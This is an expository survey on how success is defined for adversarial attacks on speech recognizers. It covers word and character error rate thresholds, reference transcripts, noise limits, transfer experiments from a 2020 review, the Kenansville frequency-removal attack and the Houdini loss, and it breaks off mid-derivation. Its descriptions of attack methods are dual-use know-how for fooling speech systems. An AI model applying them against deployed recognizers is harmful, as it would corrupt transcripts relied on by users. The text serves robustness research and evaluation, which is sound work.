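# How success is defined when attacking speech and text systems: word error rate thresholds and other adversarial criteria

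## What an adversarial criterion is and how errors in a transcript are counted

An adversarial attack is an attempt to make a machine-learning model go wrong by adding a small change, called a perturbation, to its input, such as slight shifts in the pixels of a photograph or quiet noise on top of a recording. An adversarial criterion is the rule for deciding whether the attack worked. For a model that sorts pictures into classes, the rule is usually obvious, because the model outputs one class, which either changed or didn't. A speech recognizer, a system that turns recorded speech into text, returns a whole sentence. That sentence can have one wrong word ending, one wrong word that reverses its meaning, or nothing in common with what the speaker said, or it can be a sentence that the attacker picked in advance. Researchers mostly decide which of these count as a success by setting a threshold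 on the word error rate, a measure of how far one text is from another.

### The criterion as one part of an attack

The rule is easiest to see in software for attacking image classifiers, where it is a separate piece of code. *Foolbox* (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017) describes a Python toolbox of the same name that splits an attack into a model, a criterion, a distance measure and an attack algorithm. The model takes an input and makes a prediction. The criterion defines what counts as adversarial, and the distance measure quantifies the size of a perturbation. The algorithm searches for the smallest perturbation that meets the criterion.

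With those parts in place they define the robustness of a model as the average size of the smallest perturbation that works, a measure that Szegedy and colleagues had used in 2013:

$$R = \langle \rho(x) \rangle_x, \qquad \rho(x) = \min_{\delta}\, d(x, x+\delta) \;\text{ such that } x+\delta \text{ is adversarial}$$

Here $x$ is an input, $\delta$ the perturbation and $d$ the distance measure, and the angle brackets stand for an average over many inputs. The criterion enters through the word "adversarial" at the end. If someone loosens it, so that more outputs count as failures, the search has more places to stop, and $\rho(x)$ can fall or stay put but cannot rise. The same model then gets a lower robustness score although nothing about the model has changed. (In practice nobody can find the true minimum. Rauber and colleagues recommend running as many attacks as possible and keeping the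 smallest perturbation that any of them finds, because an attack that merely fails makes a weak model look robust.)

The 2017 toolbox came with five criteria:

- misclassification, the default: the predicted class is not the original class;
- top-k misclassification: the original class is not among the k classes that the model ranks highest;
- original class probability: the model gives the original class a probability below some threshold;
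- targeted misclassification: the predicted class is the one the attacker chose;
- target class probability: the model gives the chosen class a probability above some threshold.

All five criteria are about classes, but two include a threshold, which needs care even in classification. According to the documentation of a later release of Foolbox, a low probability for the original class does not guarantee a changed prediction. With ten classes, for example, the original class is still the most likely at 28% if the other nine are at 8% each. The documentation's solution is to combine two criteria, so that an input has to satisfy both.

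Users can also write their own criterion. In the later release, this is a function that returns yes or no. Its name must include its settings, so thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 make two different criteria. The function receives a list of scores, one per class, and the number of the correct class, but a transcript is neither of these. Object detectors pose a milder version of this problem because they return a list of the things they find in a picture. In Perceptron, a similar toolkit, *Criterial for Object Detection Models* defines an image as adversarial if a class the user names is missing from that list. Sentences are harder to judge because words can be missing, extra or half right, and their order matters.

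Rauber and colleagues ask anyone who publishes a benchmark result to state the criterion, along with the software version, the inputs, the attacks, any unusual settings and the distance measure. Stating the criterion matters more in speech than in their own field, because speech has no default.

### From sound to text

A criterion applies to text that a system produces in several steps, and the last step, choosing a final sentence, matters more than one might expect. *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), describes the usual process. Software cuts the recording into overlapping frames 25 milliseconds long, with a new frame every 10 milliseconds. For each frame it computes features, commonly the energy in each of 80 or 128 frequency bands on a logarithmic scale, though some recent models skip this step and learn their own features from the raw waveform.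 Thirty seconds of sound becomes 3,000 frames. A word in conversation lasts about 250 milliseconds, or 25 frames, so a neural network has to turn a long series of frames into far fewer letters without knowing which frames belong to which letter.

One way to transcribe speech is connectionist temporal classification (CTC). The network outputs one character or a blank for every frame. A fixed rule then merges repeated characters before deleting the blanks. For example, the six frames o, o, f, blank, f, f become "off". Without the blank, the f's would all merge and the result would be "of".

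Many frame-by-frame sequences collapse to the same text in this way, and the probability of a text is the sum over all of them:

$$P(Y \mid X) = \sum_{A \to Y} \; \prod_{t} p(a_t \mid X)$$

where $X$ is the audio, $Y$ the text, $A$ any sequence that collapses to $Y$, and $a_t$ the symbol of that sequence at frame $t$. Picking the likeliest symbol in each frame can therefore give the wrong text. Take two frames, each with probability 0.6 for a blank and 0.4 for the letter "a". The likeliest single sequence is two blanks, at 0.36, which means an empty transcript. But three sequences collapse to "a", and together they have probability 0.64. Summing over every sequence costs too much for real recordings, so recognizers approximate the sum with beam search: they move through the recording with a short list of the most probable partial texts, and add together the sequences that lead to the same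 one. A language model, which scores how likely a string of words is in general, usually helps to rank the list.

Other recognizers, such as OpenAI's Whisper, use an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the frames into an internal representation, and the decoder produces the text one token (a letter or a piece of a word) at a time. The probability of each token depends on the audio and on all the tokens before it, so a single wrong token early on can change everything after it. CTC, by contrast, treats the symbols at different frames as independent given the audio.

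### Counting the errors

A recognizer's text can be longer or shorter than the correct one, so comparing them position by position does not work, because one extra word at the start would make every later word look wrong. *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications* (Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2022) gives this difference in length as the reason researchers use the word error rate instead of ordinary accuracy.

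The word error rate rests on edit distance, the smallest number of substitutions, deletions and insertions that turns one sequence into another. A computer finds it by filling in a table. Let $D(i,j)$ be the distance between the first $i$ items of one sequence, $a$, and the first $j$ items of another, $b$. Then $D(i,0)=i$, $D(0,j)=j$, and

$$D(i,j) = \min\{\, D(i-1,j)+1,\;\; D(i,j-1)+1,\;\; D(i-1,j-1)+[a_i \neq b_j] \,\}$$

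where the square bracket is 1 if the two items differ and 0 if they match. The items can be words or characters.

The word error rate (WER) is the edit distance in words divided by the length of the reference, the text that serves as the correct answer:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

with $S$ substitutions, $D$ deletions, $I$ insertions and $N$ words in the reference. The character error rate (CER) is the same thing in characters.

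Suppose someone tells a voice assistant to "turn off the kitchen light" and the recognizer writes "turn on the kitchen lights". Two of the five words are wrong, so the word error rate (WER) is 40%. Changing "off" to "on" takes one character substitution and one deletion, and changing "light" to "lights" takes one insertion. That makes 3 errors in 26 characters, counting spaces, for a character error rate (CER) of about 12%. If an attack had to cause an error rate of at least 30% to count as a success, this one would succeed by WER but fail by CER.

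Two smaller mistakes show something else:

| What the recognizer writes | Word errors | WER | Character errors | CER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| turn on the kitchen lights | 2 | 40% | 3 | 11.5% |
| turn on the kitchen light | 1 | 20% | 2 | 7.7% |
| turn off kitchen light | 1 | 20% | 4 | 15.4% |

The error in the second row reverses what the speaker wanted, while the one in the third is harmless. Their WERs are equal, and the harmless one's CER is twice as high. Jurafsky and Martin note that researchers would generally like a measure that gives more weight to a word like "Tuesday" than to a word like "of", but have found it difficult to agree on one that suits every use. The thresholds in this field therefore measure how much of the text changed, which only loosely indicates how much damage the change did.

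Even a plain count of errors depends on how the two texts are standardized. Before computing a WER, researchers normally remove fillers such as "um", treat "I'm" and "I am" as the same, write "$100" as "one hundred dollars" and settle on British or American spelling. If an attacker skips this step and counts any error as success, a change from "color" to "colour" counts as a successful attack.

The WER can also exceed 100%, because the recognizer can insert any number of words while $N$ stays fixed. If the speaker says "stop" and the recognizer writes "it stopped", there is one substitution and one insertion against a single reference word, so the WER is 200%. *DistriBlock* (Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer, 2023), a study of how to detect attacks, tested a standard untargeted attack on seven recognizers in four languages. Five of them ended with a WER of 100% or more, the highest at 126%.

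The averaging method also matters for short clips like that one. Suppose a test set has two clips, and the recognizer hears "stop" as "it stopped" but transcribes a 19-word sentence perfectly. The average of the two WERs is 100%. The pooled rate, all errors divided by all reference words, is 2 in 20, or 10%. Capping each clip's WER at 100% before averaging gives 50%. All three calculations are valid, so readers can't tell which one a paper used if it reports only "WER".

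### A threshold turns the error rate into a criterion

Write $f(x)$ for the text that a recognizer produces from the recording $x$, and $\text{WER}(r, h)$ for the error rate of a text $h$ against a reference $r$. An untargeted attack only tries to make the output wrong. It succeeds if

$$\text{WER}(r,\, f(x+\delta)) > t$$

for some threshold $t$. A targeted attack tries to produce a sentence $y^*$ of the attacker's choice, and it succeeds if

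$$\text{WER}(y^*,\, f(x+\delta)) \le t.$$

The CER can replace the WER in either threshold, as in a well-known attack with one universal noise, which uses a CER threshold of 50%. Attacks on translation systems use similar rules with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. The success rate is the share of clips for which the attack meets the criterion.

For targeted attacks the threshold is often zero. *Dompteur* (Eisenhofer and colleagues, 2021) counts a targeted example as successful only at a WER of 0% against the target. An example from *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition using Joint Adversarial Fine-tuning* (Joshi, Kataria and colleagues, 2022) shows what can count as success under a looser threshold. The attacker wants "Transfer $1000 from my account", and the recognizer writes "Transfer a sand from my account". Against the target that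 is one substitution and one insertion in five words, a WER of 40%. (If the sum is spelled out as "one thousand dollars", there are three errors in seven words, or 43%.) With $t$ at 50%, the attack succeeds even though the transcript is missing the amount, the one word that mattered to a thief. It also succeeds completely as an untargeted attack, because the output shares no word with what the speaker said.

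Experiments also show that noise can spoil a transcript without producing the phrase the attacker chose. Joshi and colleagues added noise designed to make their recognizer output chosen phrases, then measured the WER against both the true text and the chosen phrase. With only seven attack steps, the WER against the phrase stayed above 90% at every noise level they tried, so the targeted attack failed. The same noise raised the WER against the true text from about 4.5% to 64% at a medium noise level and to 96% at a high one. With 500 steps at the medium level, the WER was 98% against the true text and 41% against the phrase. Whether that last result counts as a successful targeted attack depends on $t$.

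Some researchers report a graded score instead of applying a threshold. Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, define the targeted success rate as $\max(1-\text{WER}, 0)$ against the target, and the untargeted one as $\min(\text{WER}, 1)$ against the correct text. They made noise for 85 clips using a few recognizers and played the results to others, to see whether the attack would transfer, that is, also work on models it was not made for. On one large recognizer the targeted rate was 80.9%. Because the formula gives partial credit, this could mean that about four clips in five yielded the attacker's sentence, but it could equally mean that every clip had about a fifth of its words wrong, in which case the success rate under a zero threshold would be zero. It seems better to report two kinds of figure, as *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial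 attacks* (Olivier and Raj, 2022) does: the WER against the target, and the fraction of inputs for which a successful example was found.

Graded scores also need a baseline for chance. Olivier and colleagues found that two random sentences have a CER of about 80–85% against each other, since any two English texts share many letters in roughly the same order. A character-level score of 15 or 20% can therefore be pure chance, and they call an attack partly successful only when the score is above 20%. For untargeted attacks, the same finding puts a practical ceiling on CER at about 80%, because an output with that score is already about as unrelated to the speech as a random sentence.

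The results of Pizarro and colleagues show how much the choice of $t$ can affect the success rate of an untargeted attack. Besides the WER, they report the sentence error rate, the share of clips with at least one error, which is the success rate for $t=0$. One of their attacks used a genetic algorithm, which improves its noise by trial and error without access to the model's internals. Against an English recognizer, it put at least one error into 77 of 100 transcripts, a success rate of 77% for $t=0$, but the average WER was only 17.8%. If this is an average over clips, the success rate with a threshold of 50% is at most 35%, because 36 clips above 50% would by themselves pull the average above 18%. Pizarro and colleagues describe the attack's effect on the WER as minimal.

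### Which text serves as the reference

The untargeted rule has a gap in it: the reference $r$. The obvious candidate is the true text, what the speaker said. The trouble is that recognizers make mistakes without any help. Before any attack, the seven recognizers of Pizarro and colleagues had at least one error in 20 to 52 of 100 clean clips. With the true text as reference and $t=0$, every one of those clips meets the criterion with no perturbation at all. In the terms of Foolbox's formula, $\rho(x)$ is zero for each of them, and the average $R$ sinks accordingly. (Images have this problem as well. A picture that the classifier already gets wrong is adversarial from the start.)

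A weak attack can then be credited with errors that it did not cause. Pizarro and colleagues also ran the Kenansville attack, which removes some of the frequencies in a recording. At its gentlest setting, 24 of 100 transcripts from the English recognizer had an error against the true text. Counting each of these as a success gives the attack a success rate of 24%, but 20 of 100 transcripts of untouched recordings also had an error.

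A higher threshold makes the problem less visible but does not remove it, and how high it has to be depends on the speech. Jurafsky and Martin list error rates of about 1.4% for clearly read audiobooks and 25.5% for dinner-party conversation recorded by distant microphones. A threshold of 20% is demanding for the audiobooks, but the average error rate for the dinner-party conversation exceeds it without any attack.

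The alternative is to compare with the recognizer's own transcript of the clean recording, $r = f(x)$. The WER is then zero without a perturbation, so no clip can count as adversarial before the attack. However, this method can count a corrected transcript as an error. In the example of Joshi and colleagues, a person hears "This is the human ASR output" (ASR stands for automatic speech recognition) and the recognizer outputs "Thus is the real ASR output". If added noise happened to correct both mistakes, the WER against $r$ would be 2 in 6, or 33%, and a rule with $t$ at 30% would record a perfect transcript as a successful attack. This is presumably rare, and it is the easier of the two defects to tolerate. A third option is to test only clips that the recognizer transcribes correctly, which makes the two references the same. This would have excluded between a fifth and a half of the clips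 used by Pizarro and colleagues, leaving only the easy ones.

Switching the reference between the true text and the clean transcript changes the average WER by at most the recognizer's WER on clean speech, apart from small differences in length. Edit distance obeys the triangle inequality, so the attacked output's distances to the two references can differ by no more than the distance between those references. The limit is about 3 points for the English recognizer just mentioned and nearly 16 for an Italian one in the same study. Papers are not always clear about which reference they used. *DistriBlock* names the clean transcript in the caption of its main results for untargeted attacks, but names the true text in the running text and in an appendix with the same figures.

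Targeted attacks have a fixed reference, the chosen sentence, but with $t$ above zero they can run into the same difficulty. If the speech is "turn off the kitchen light" and the target is "turn on the kitchen light", the WER between them is 20%, so a correct transcript of the unmodified clip already counts as a success under any threshold of 20% or more. With $t=0$ this can only happen if the recognizer wrongly transcribes the clean clip as exactly the target.

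### How quiet the noise has to be

An attacker who may add any amount of noise can always wreck a transcript, so a criterion on the output means little without a limit on the perturbation. In speech the usual measure is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels:

$$\text{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\lVert x \rVert_2^2}{\lVert \delta \rVert_2^2}$$

The fraction is the energy of the speech divided by the energy of the noise, where energy is the sum of the squared samples. If the speech has 1,000 times the energy of the noise, the SNR is 30 decibels, and the noise has roughly one thirty-second of the speech's amplitude. Every further 10 decibels cuts the energy of the noise to a tenth.

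The limit on noise is a judgment about what people can hear. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) says people typically find the noise hard to perceive above an SNR of 20 to 25 decibels. Olivier and colleagues adjusted their noise to reach 30 decibels on average. *There is more than one kind of robustness* (2022), a study of attacks on Whisper, makes the limit part of the criterion, counting an attack as successful only if the SNR is above 30 decibels. This combines two criteria, as can be done in Foolbox, except that one of them applies to the input.

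Researchers can also fix the noise and count successes, as Olivier and colleagues did, or fix the criterion and measure how much noise it takes to meet it. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* uses the second method for a strong targeted attack, so a defense is good if it forces the attacker to use louder noise. This applies Foolbox's definition of robustness to sound, with the SNR as the distance measure.

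Decibel figures from different papers are often not comparable. *Dompteur* uses a segmental SNR, which takes the ratio separately for each 16-millisecond stretch and then averages the decibels. Suppose a recording is half speech and half pause, with steady noise throughout, and the ratio is 40 decibels in the speech and minus 10 in the pause, where there is hardly any signal. The segmental SNR is then 15 decibels, while the ordinary SNR is 37. Another measure compares only the loudest sample of the recording with the loudest sample of the noise. Pizarro and colleagues report both this measure and the segmental SNR. For one targeted attack on their Italian recognizer, the values are 44.5 and 17.8 decibels respectively, for the same noise on the same clips. That attack would meet a 30-decibel limit by the loudest-sample measure but not by the segmental SNR.

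## How attacks on speech differ from attacks on images: the 2020 review and its transfer tests

In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey common in computer security), Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) sorted 18 published attacks on voice systems by the attacker's goals and resources. They also argued that what people had learned from attacking images mostly does not carry over to speech. Their main evidence was an experiment in which noise made for one recognizer almost never worked on another. That result depends heavily on their criterion for success, an exact match with a sentence chosen by the attacker.

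### From pixels to sound

Most attacks in both fields use gradient descent. The attacker picks an output $y$ and looks for the perturbation that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; \ell(x+\delta,\, y) + c\,\lVert \delta \rVert$$

where $\ell$ is a loss, a number that falls as the model finds $y$ more likely, and $c$ sets the penalty for a large perturbation. The gradient gives the direction in which to nudge each pixel or sound sample, and the attacker takes many small steps that way. For an untargeted attack, $y$ is the correct output and the loss changes sign, so the steps make the model's error grow.

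Attacks on speech can target the processing that comes before the neural network. Image classifiers usually take raw pixels, whereas many speech recognizers of the time first converted the sound using fixed formulas written by engineers, most commonly into mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs). To compute these, software takes the logarithmic energies in each frame's frequency bands, which are spaced to imitate the ear, then applies a cosine transform and keeps only the numbers that hold most of the information. Each frame loses detail, but not quite the same detail that a human ear loses. An attacker can exploit that mismatch without gradients and with little knowledge of the network. Abdullah and colleagues call this a signal-processing attack and describe it as unique to speech so far. That may be a little strong, because another review, *SoK* by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021),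 describes a similar attack on images, in which a picture turns into a different one when software shrinks it to the size a classifier needs.

Speech recognizers also differ from image classifiers in how they use context over time. Many recognizers used recurrent networks, which pass a running summary of the sound from one frame to the next. To get a gradient, the attacker has to trace the computation back through every frame, and over that many steps the gradient can shrink to almost nothing or become extremely large. This makes a recognizer harder to steer toward a chosen transcript. But a disturbance at one moment can also cause errors in the words after it, which helps an attacker who only wants to make the transcript wrong.

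Then there is the output. A classifier picks the class with the highest score, but a recognizer has to search for a sentence, and beam search makes hard choices about which partial texts to keep. A slight change in the sound usually leaves the text exactly as it was, until suddenly a word flips. That gives no usable gradient, so the attacker has to optimize a smooth substitute, such as the loss used in training, and hope that the search then settles on the right text. The review warns that it may not. (The review also counts discrete input as a difference. This fits a translator, which reads words, but a recording is about as continuous as a photograph.)

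Finally, the noise has to reach the machine, and it arrives intact if the attacker can submit a sound file. Playing it through a loudspeaker adds echoes and background noise, and a telephone network compresses it and loses pieces. Printed pictures have similar problems with camera angle and lighting, though Chen and colleagues consider the loss between object and camera small enough to ignore in many cases. In 2020, only a few attacks that sounded clean to people worked over the air. Only one worked over a phone line, and it did not let the attacker choose the output.

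Chen and colleagues also list input size as a difference, comparing the 8,000 samples in a second of sound with the 784 pixels in a small image of a handwritten digit. But an ordinary photo classifier takes around 150,000 numbers, so size doesn't really separate the fields. Some of the other differences have also faded. The Wav2Vec2 family of recognizers that Olivier and colleagues attacked in 2022 works on raw sound and has no recurrent layers, though speech recognition still involves searching for a sentence.

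### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

The review's example of an untargeted attack uses a recording of the word "lock". The attack succeeds if the recognizer transcribes it as anything else. This is the default rule for images, applied to transcriptions instead of classes, and is equivalent to counting any WER above zero as success.

The rule works well for single words, but it gets easier to satisfy as sentences get longer. Suppose some noise gives each word an independent 5% chance of being transcribed wrongly. A one-word command then fails 5% of the time, but a 15-word sentence contains an error 54% of the time. A targeted attack with a zero threshold gets harder with length, because every word has to match the target. The review is also unclear about which transcription the output should be compared with, because it describes the goal both as any output different from the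 original output and as any transcription other than the correct one.

Of the 18 attacks in the review's table, 17 are targeted. According to the review, some targets are easier than others. For example, "lock" may be easier to turn into "clock" than into "open".

It sorts the attacker's knowledge by the parts of the system: its task, preprocessing, feature extraction, neural network and decoding.

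| Attacker | What the attacker knows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | every part | an open-source recognizer |
| Grey-box | some parts | a commercial service with partly public documentation |
| Black-box | only the task, such as transcribing English | Alexa, Siri |
| No-box | nothing | a government system that transcribes phone calls |

These levels also affect whether an attacker can check the criterion. An attack program typically changes the sound, checks the output and stops once the output meets the criterion. A no-box attacker never sees a transcript, so they must run the program against another recognizer and rely on the attack transferring to the target. This is why the review's transfer tests matter so much.

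The review also records granularity, meaning how much of the input the attacker changes and how much of the output changes in response. Either can be a phoneme (a single speech sound), a word or a sentence. An attack that alters one vowel and ruins a whole sentence has phoneme-level input and sentence-level output. Output granularity is close to being a success criterion because it separates one wrong word from a ruined sentence, while the "any other transcription" rule does not distinguish them.

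### The Kenansville attack

*Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues, 2019) describes the only untargeted attack in the table. It made a recognizer transcribe "no evil" as "Kenansville", the name of a town in Florida. The intended user is a dissident whose government transcribes phone calls and searches them for keywords. The dissident needs the transcript to be wrong, but it can be wrong in any way, and the other person on the call must still be able to understand what is said.

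The attack removes parts of a recording instead of adding noise. It splits the recording into components, either frequencies or patterns derived from the recording itself by singular spectrum analysis, then deletes every component weaker than some cutoff and recombines the rest. A binary search adjusts the cutoff in at most 15 queries, raising it if the recognizer still gives its original transcript and lowering it, to preserve sound quality, if the transcript changes. The attack is based on the idea that recognizers rely on faint parts of speech that people hardly hear.

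On recordings of the 1,000 most common English words, an attack succeeded if the recognizer got the word wrong. With one word per clip, the task is practically image classification. Each of the five recognizers in this test, two of them Google's, eventually failed on at least 85% of the words. Abdullah and colleagues took the average distortion from the compression used in older mobile networks as the limit of what people can understand, and the distortion from the attacks stayed below it.

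For whole sentences they used a different measure. They altered a single phoneme, about 31 milliseconds of sound on average, and compared the transcripts before and after by cosine similarity. This counts how often each word occurs in each text and treats the counts as vectors $a$ and $b$:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical texts and 0 for texts with no word in common. In one of their examples, "then the choreographer must arbitrate" became "Democrat ographer must arbitrate". The texts share two words, so the similarity is $2/(\sqrt{5}\sqrt{4})$, or 0.45, and the WER is 60%. The two measures often roughly agree, as they do here, but cosine similarity ignores word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have a similarity of 1 despite a WER of 67%.

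The average similarity was 0.36 for Wit, a service from Facebook, and 0.78 for Google's standard recognizer. Abdullah and colleagues take this to mean that one damaged sound makes Wit miss about seven words in ten and Google about two. They set no threshold for this test, so these figures measure how much damage the attack did, not how often it succeeded. A success rate that counted any mistake would have hidden the difference between the services if both nearly always made at least one.

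The claim that people don't notice altered speech is weaker than it looks. In a phone test with 61 listeners, accuracy was 98% for untouched speech and 90% for altered speech (p = 0.024). This difference was not significant at the 0.01 threshold the study had set in advance, but it would have been at the more usual threshold of 0.05.

They also report that the attack transfers, with clips made against Google's telephone recognizer having at least a 42% chance of working on each of the others. This figure is the share of clips whose distortion was at least as large as the average that the other recognizer needed, not a count of wrong transcripts. It is a reasonable estimate, but it assumes that success depends on how much sound is missing, not which parts.

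### The transfer tests

In the review, Abdullah and colleagues directly tested attacks that do use gradients. They trained nine copies of DeepSpeech, an open-source recognizer with a recurrent network, to a WER of about 8%. The copies had the same design, settings and training data, and differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights. The test clips were 98 audiobook recordings that every copy transcribed correctly.

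They then used Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack to make one copy output eleven chosen sentences, such as "open the door" and "transfer money to my account". During 1,000 steps per clip, they saved many versions, some with quiet noise that barely worked and others with louder noise and transcripts the model was more confident in. They played the resulting 17,243 recordings to the other copies and counted transfer as a success only if another copy output the chosen sentence.

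None of the attacks transferred, and the chosen sentences weren't among the ten texts that the other copies ranked as most likely. Abdullah and colleagues then trained more copies with the seed also kept the same, and again nothing transferred. They attribute this to graphics processors, whose calculations vary slightly each time, so two training runs with identical settings still produce different models.

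To check that the attack itself wasn't at fault, they repeated the test with projected gradient descent, a standard method from image research that can keep strengthening an attack well past the point where it first works. The quietest speech attacks, such as those that hide noise under louder sounds, tend to stop at that point. None of the recordings transferred. The review gives their total as 239,968, but its rows add up to 304,261, apparently because the total leaves out "open the door".

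These totals make the evidence look broader than it is. The 17,243 recordings are versions of at most 1,078 combinations of clip and sentence, all for one type of recognizer. Still, zero is a striking result for models that are nearly identical.

Some recordings did transfer when the target was easy. For each clip, the team used the text that the recognizer ranked second, after the correct one, as the target. If the speaker says "Mary had a little lamb", the target might be "Mary belittled a lamb". With quiet noise, 6.5% of these attacks transferred, and with louder noise, 40% did. When the target was the third-ranked text, the rates were 3% and 31%.

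### A particular sentence or just a wrong one

Earlier in the review, transfer means that a second model also misclassifies the input, but in the appendix it means that the second model produces the same chosen sentence. This change matters because the appendix gives no figure for how often the other copies transcribed the attacked recordings correctly. They may have been wrong every time, and the count would still show no successes.

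The best evidence comes from Olivier and colleagues, who measured both targeted and untargeted success on the same recordings. Four of the recognizers they tested had no self-supervised pretraining, a stage in which a model learns from speech without transcripts by predicting hidden parts of it. On these four, the targeted success rate was 6–8%, which could be little more than common words that happened to match, so the attack failed to transfer by this measure. But the untargeted rate was 63–91%, which means the attack destroyed most of the text. One of the four already had a WER of 22% on clean speech, but the others were at 2–4%, so the noise caused nearly all of their errors.

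This doesn't prove that the DeepSpeech copies failed in the same way, since Olivier and colleagues optimized their noise for longer and against two recognizers at once. But it does undercut the review's conclusion, based on its tests, that white-box attacks are little threat to products such as Alexa. That conclusion may be right for an attacker who needs the system to transcribe a specific phrase, such as "transfer money to my account", but it doesn't follow for someone who only wants to ruin a transcript.

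Olivier and colleagues also tested the effect of the target directly. They trained five small recognizers and attacked them with the sole aim of adding "But" to the start of the transcript. On average, 18% of these attacks transferred. They found that a demanding target prevents transfer for images too. When an image attack had to determine the order of the top few classes instead of only the top class, transfer fell from over 30% to about 10%, roughly chance level, though the attack still worked over 95% of the time on the model it was made for.

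In 2022, Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues tried to find out which parts of a speech recognizer limit the transfer of attacks (*Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*). No attacks transferred between real recognizers, whatever the researchers changed, so they built a tiny recognizer that knew only the spoken digits one to nine. They trained five copies of each version and counted how often an attack that made one copy output a chosen digit did the same to another copy.

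| Version of the recognizer | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|
| Baseline: MFCCs, recurrent network, text spelled out in characters | 42% |
| Learned features instead of MFCCs | 60% |
| No recurrent network | 88% |
| One label per clip instead of characters | 99% |
| 30 possible words instead of 9 | 19% |
| Four digits per clip instead of one | 4% |

These results support much of the 2020 list of differences, since hand-designed features, context and sequence output all reduced transfer. But the last row may reflect the criterion more than the recognizer. If each digit transfers 42% of the time, independently of the others, all four transfer about 3% of the time ($0.42^4$). The measured rate is 4%, so requiring four correct words instead of one could explain the drop by itself.

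The same arithmetic can't explain all of the 2020 result. Even if each word transferred at the 19% rate of the 30-word version, about 0.7% of attempts at the three-word sentence "Open the door" should transfer, or about 15 of the 2,253 recordings made for it in the first test. None did, so a full-sized recognizer with a large vocabulary must also make each word less likely to transfer.

Chen and colleagues rejected the 2020 finding. They thought the noise was fitted too closely to one model, and they used the same basic attack with extra steps to make the noise sturdier. Five of their ten target phrases then transferred from DeepSpeech to Microsoft's commercial service. Their criterion was looser. The phrase only had to appear among the five most likely texts for Microsoft's service, and among the ten most likely for other versions of DeepSpeech. This can't be the main reason for the disagreement,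 because the 2020 team also searched the top ten and found nothing. Loudness probably matters more. The signal-to-noise ratio was only 4 to 12 decibels, and at 5 decibels the noise has almost a third of the energy of the original sound. Their high counts also come from few independent attempts. "Where is my car" worked on a later DeepSpeech version in 140 of 141 recordings, but all 141 were snapshots of one attack on a two-second song clip.

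Results on newer recognizers have since weakened the 2020 finding, even for attacks that target a chosen sentence. With noise at 30 decibels, Olivier and colleagues reached targeted success rates of 50–81% on six recognizers with self-supervised pretraining, giving partly correct sentences proportional credit. They argue that such pretraining leads separate models to learn similar features of speech, so noise aimed at one model's features also works on another's. The 2020 review had noted one exception, the CommanderSong attack, which transferred from one recognizer to a commercial one. It suggested that the commercial one might be a fine-tuned version of the first, meaning the same model with further training. Fine-tuning a shared base model has since become common, and *TransferBreaker* (2026) is about how to stop attacks from transferring to the resulting recognizers.

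## Houdini: an attack that aims at the word error rate itself

Most gradient attacks on speech recognizers increase the recognizer's training loss, but researchers then score the results by WER. In *Houdini*, Cisse, Adi and colleagues (2017) tried to attack the WER directly by building a loss that contains it. With the same limit on the noise, their attack produced up to 2.3 times the WER of an attack on the training loss. It is less clear that including the WER in the loss contributed much to this increase.

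### Equal losses, unequal errors

Because the WER changes in jumps, an attacker has to optimize a smooth substitute. For a CTC recognizer this is usually the training loss, $-\log P(y \mid x)$, where $y$ is the true text. This loss grows as the true text becomes less likely, but it does not depend on which text becomes likely instead.

Suppose someone says "turn off the kitchen light", and two different noises each cut the probability of the true text from 0.8 to 0.2:

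| | Clean clip | Noise A | Noise B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true text | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Training loss | 0.22 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Likeliest text | turn off the kitchen light | turn off the kitchen lights | turn of a chicken light |
| Its probability | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Word errors | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| WER | 0% | 20% | 60% |

An attacker who watches only the training loss can't tell A from B. Another noise could produce the same loss without causing errors, if it left the true text at 0.2 and every other text below that.

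Bahdanau, Serdyuk and colleagues (2015), in *Task Loss Estimation for Sequence Prediction*, call a substitute loss consistent if minimizing it also minimizes the task loss, the measure people care about. Cisse and colleagues note that CTC has no known guarantee of this, so one can hope for a strong correlation at best. Someone training a recognizer wants a substitute that stays above the WER, so that pushing it down forces the WER down, but an attacker needs one that stays below the WER, so that pushing it up forces the WER up. The training loss doesn't stay below the WER, since it can grow without limit while the WER stays the same.

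### Building the loss

Let $g(x,y)$ be the score that the recognizer gives to text $y$ for recording $x$. For a CTC recognizer it comes from $P(y \mid x)$, which software already computes during training. Let $\hat{y}$ be the text that the recognizer outputs, the one with the highest score. The margin between the true text and the output is

$$m = g(x,y) - g(x,\hat{y})$$

and the Houdini loss is

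$$\ell_H = P_{\gamma \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)}\,[\,m < \gamma\,] \cdot \text{WER}(y,\hat{y})$$

where $\gamma$ is a random number from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The probability measures how far $\hat{y}$'s score is ahead of the true text's. If the true text is far ahead, $m$ is large and a random $\gamma$ almost never exceeds it, so the probability is close to 0. It is 0.5 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as $\hat{y}$'s lead grows. Without the random number, it would be another useless jump, from 0 to 1, and the noise turns that jump into a slope. The WER then weights the probability by how bad $\hat{y}$ would be as a transcript.

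To get the gradient, write the probability as an integral:

$$P[m<\gamma] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \int_m^\infty e^{-v^2/2}\, dv$$

Raising the lower limit removes a sliver of area, so the derivative with respect to $m$ is $-e^{-m^2/2}/\sqrt{2\pi}$. The margin rises with the true text's score and falls with the score of $\hat{y}$, which gives

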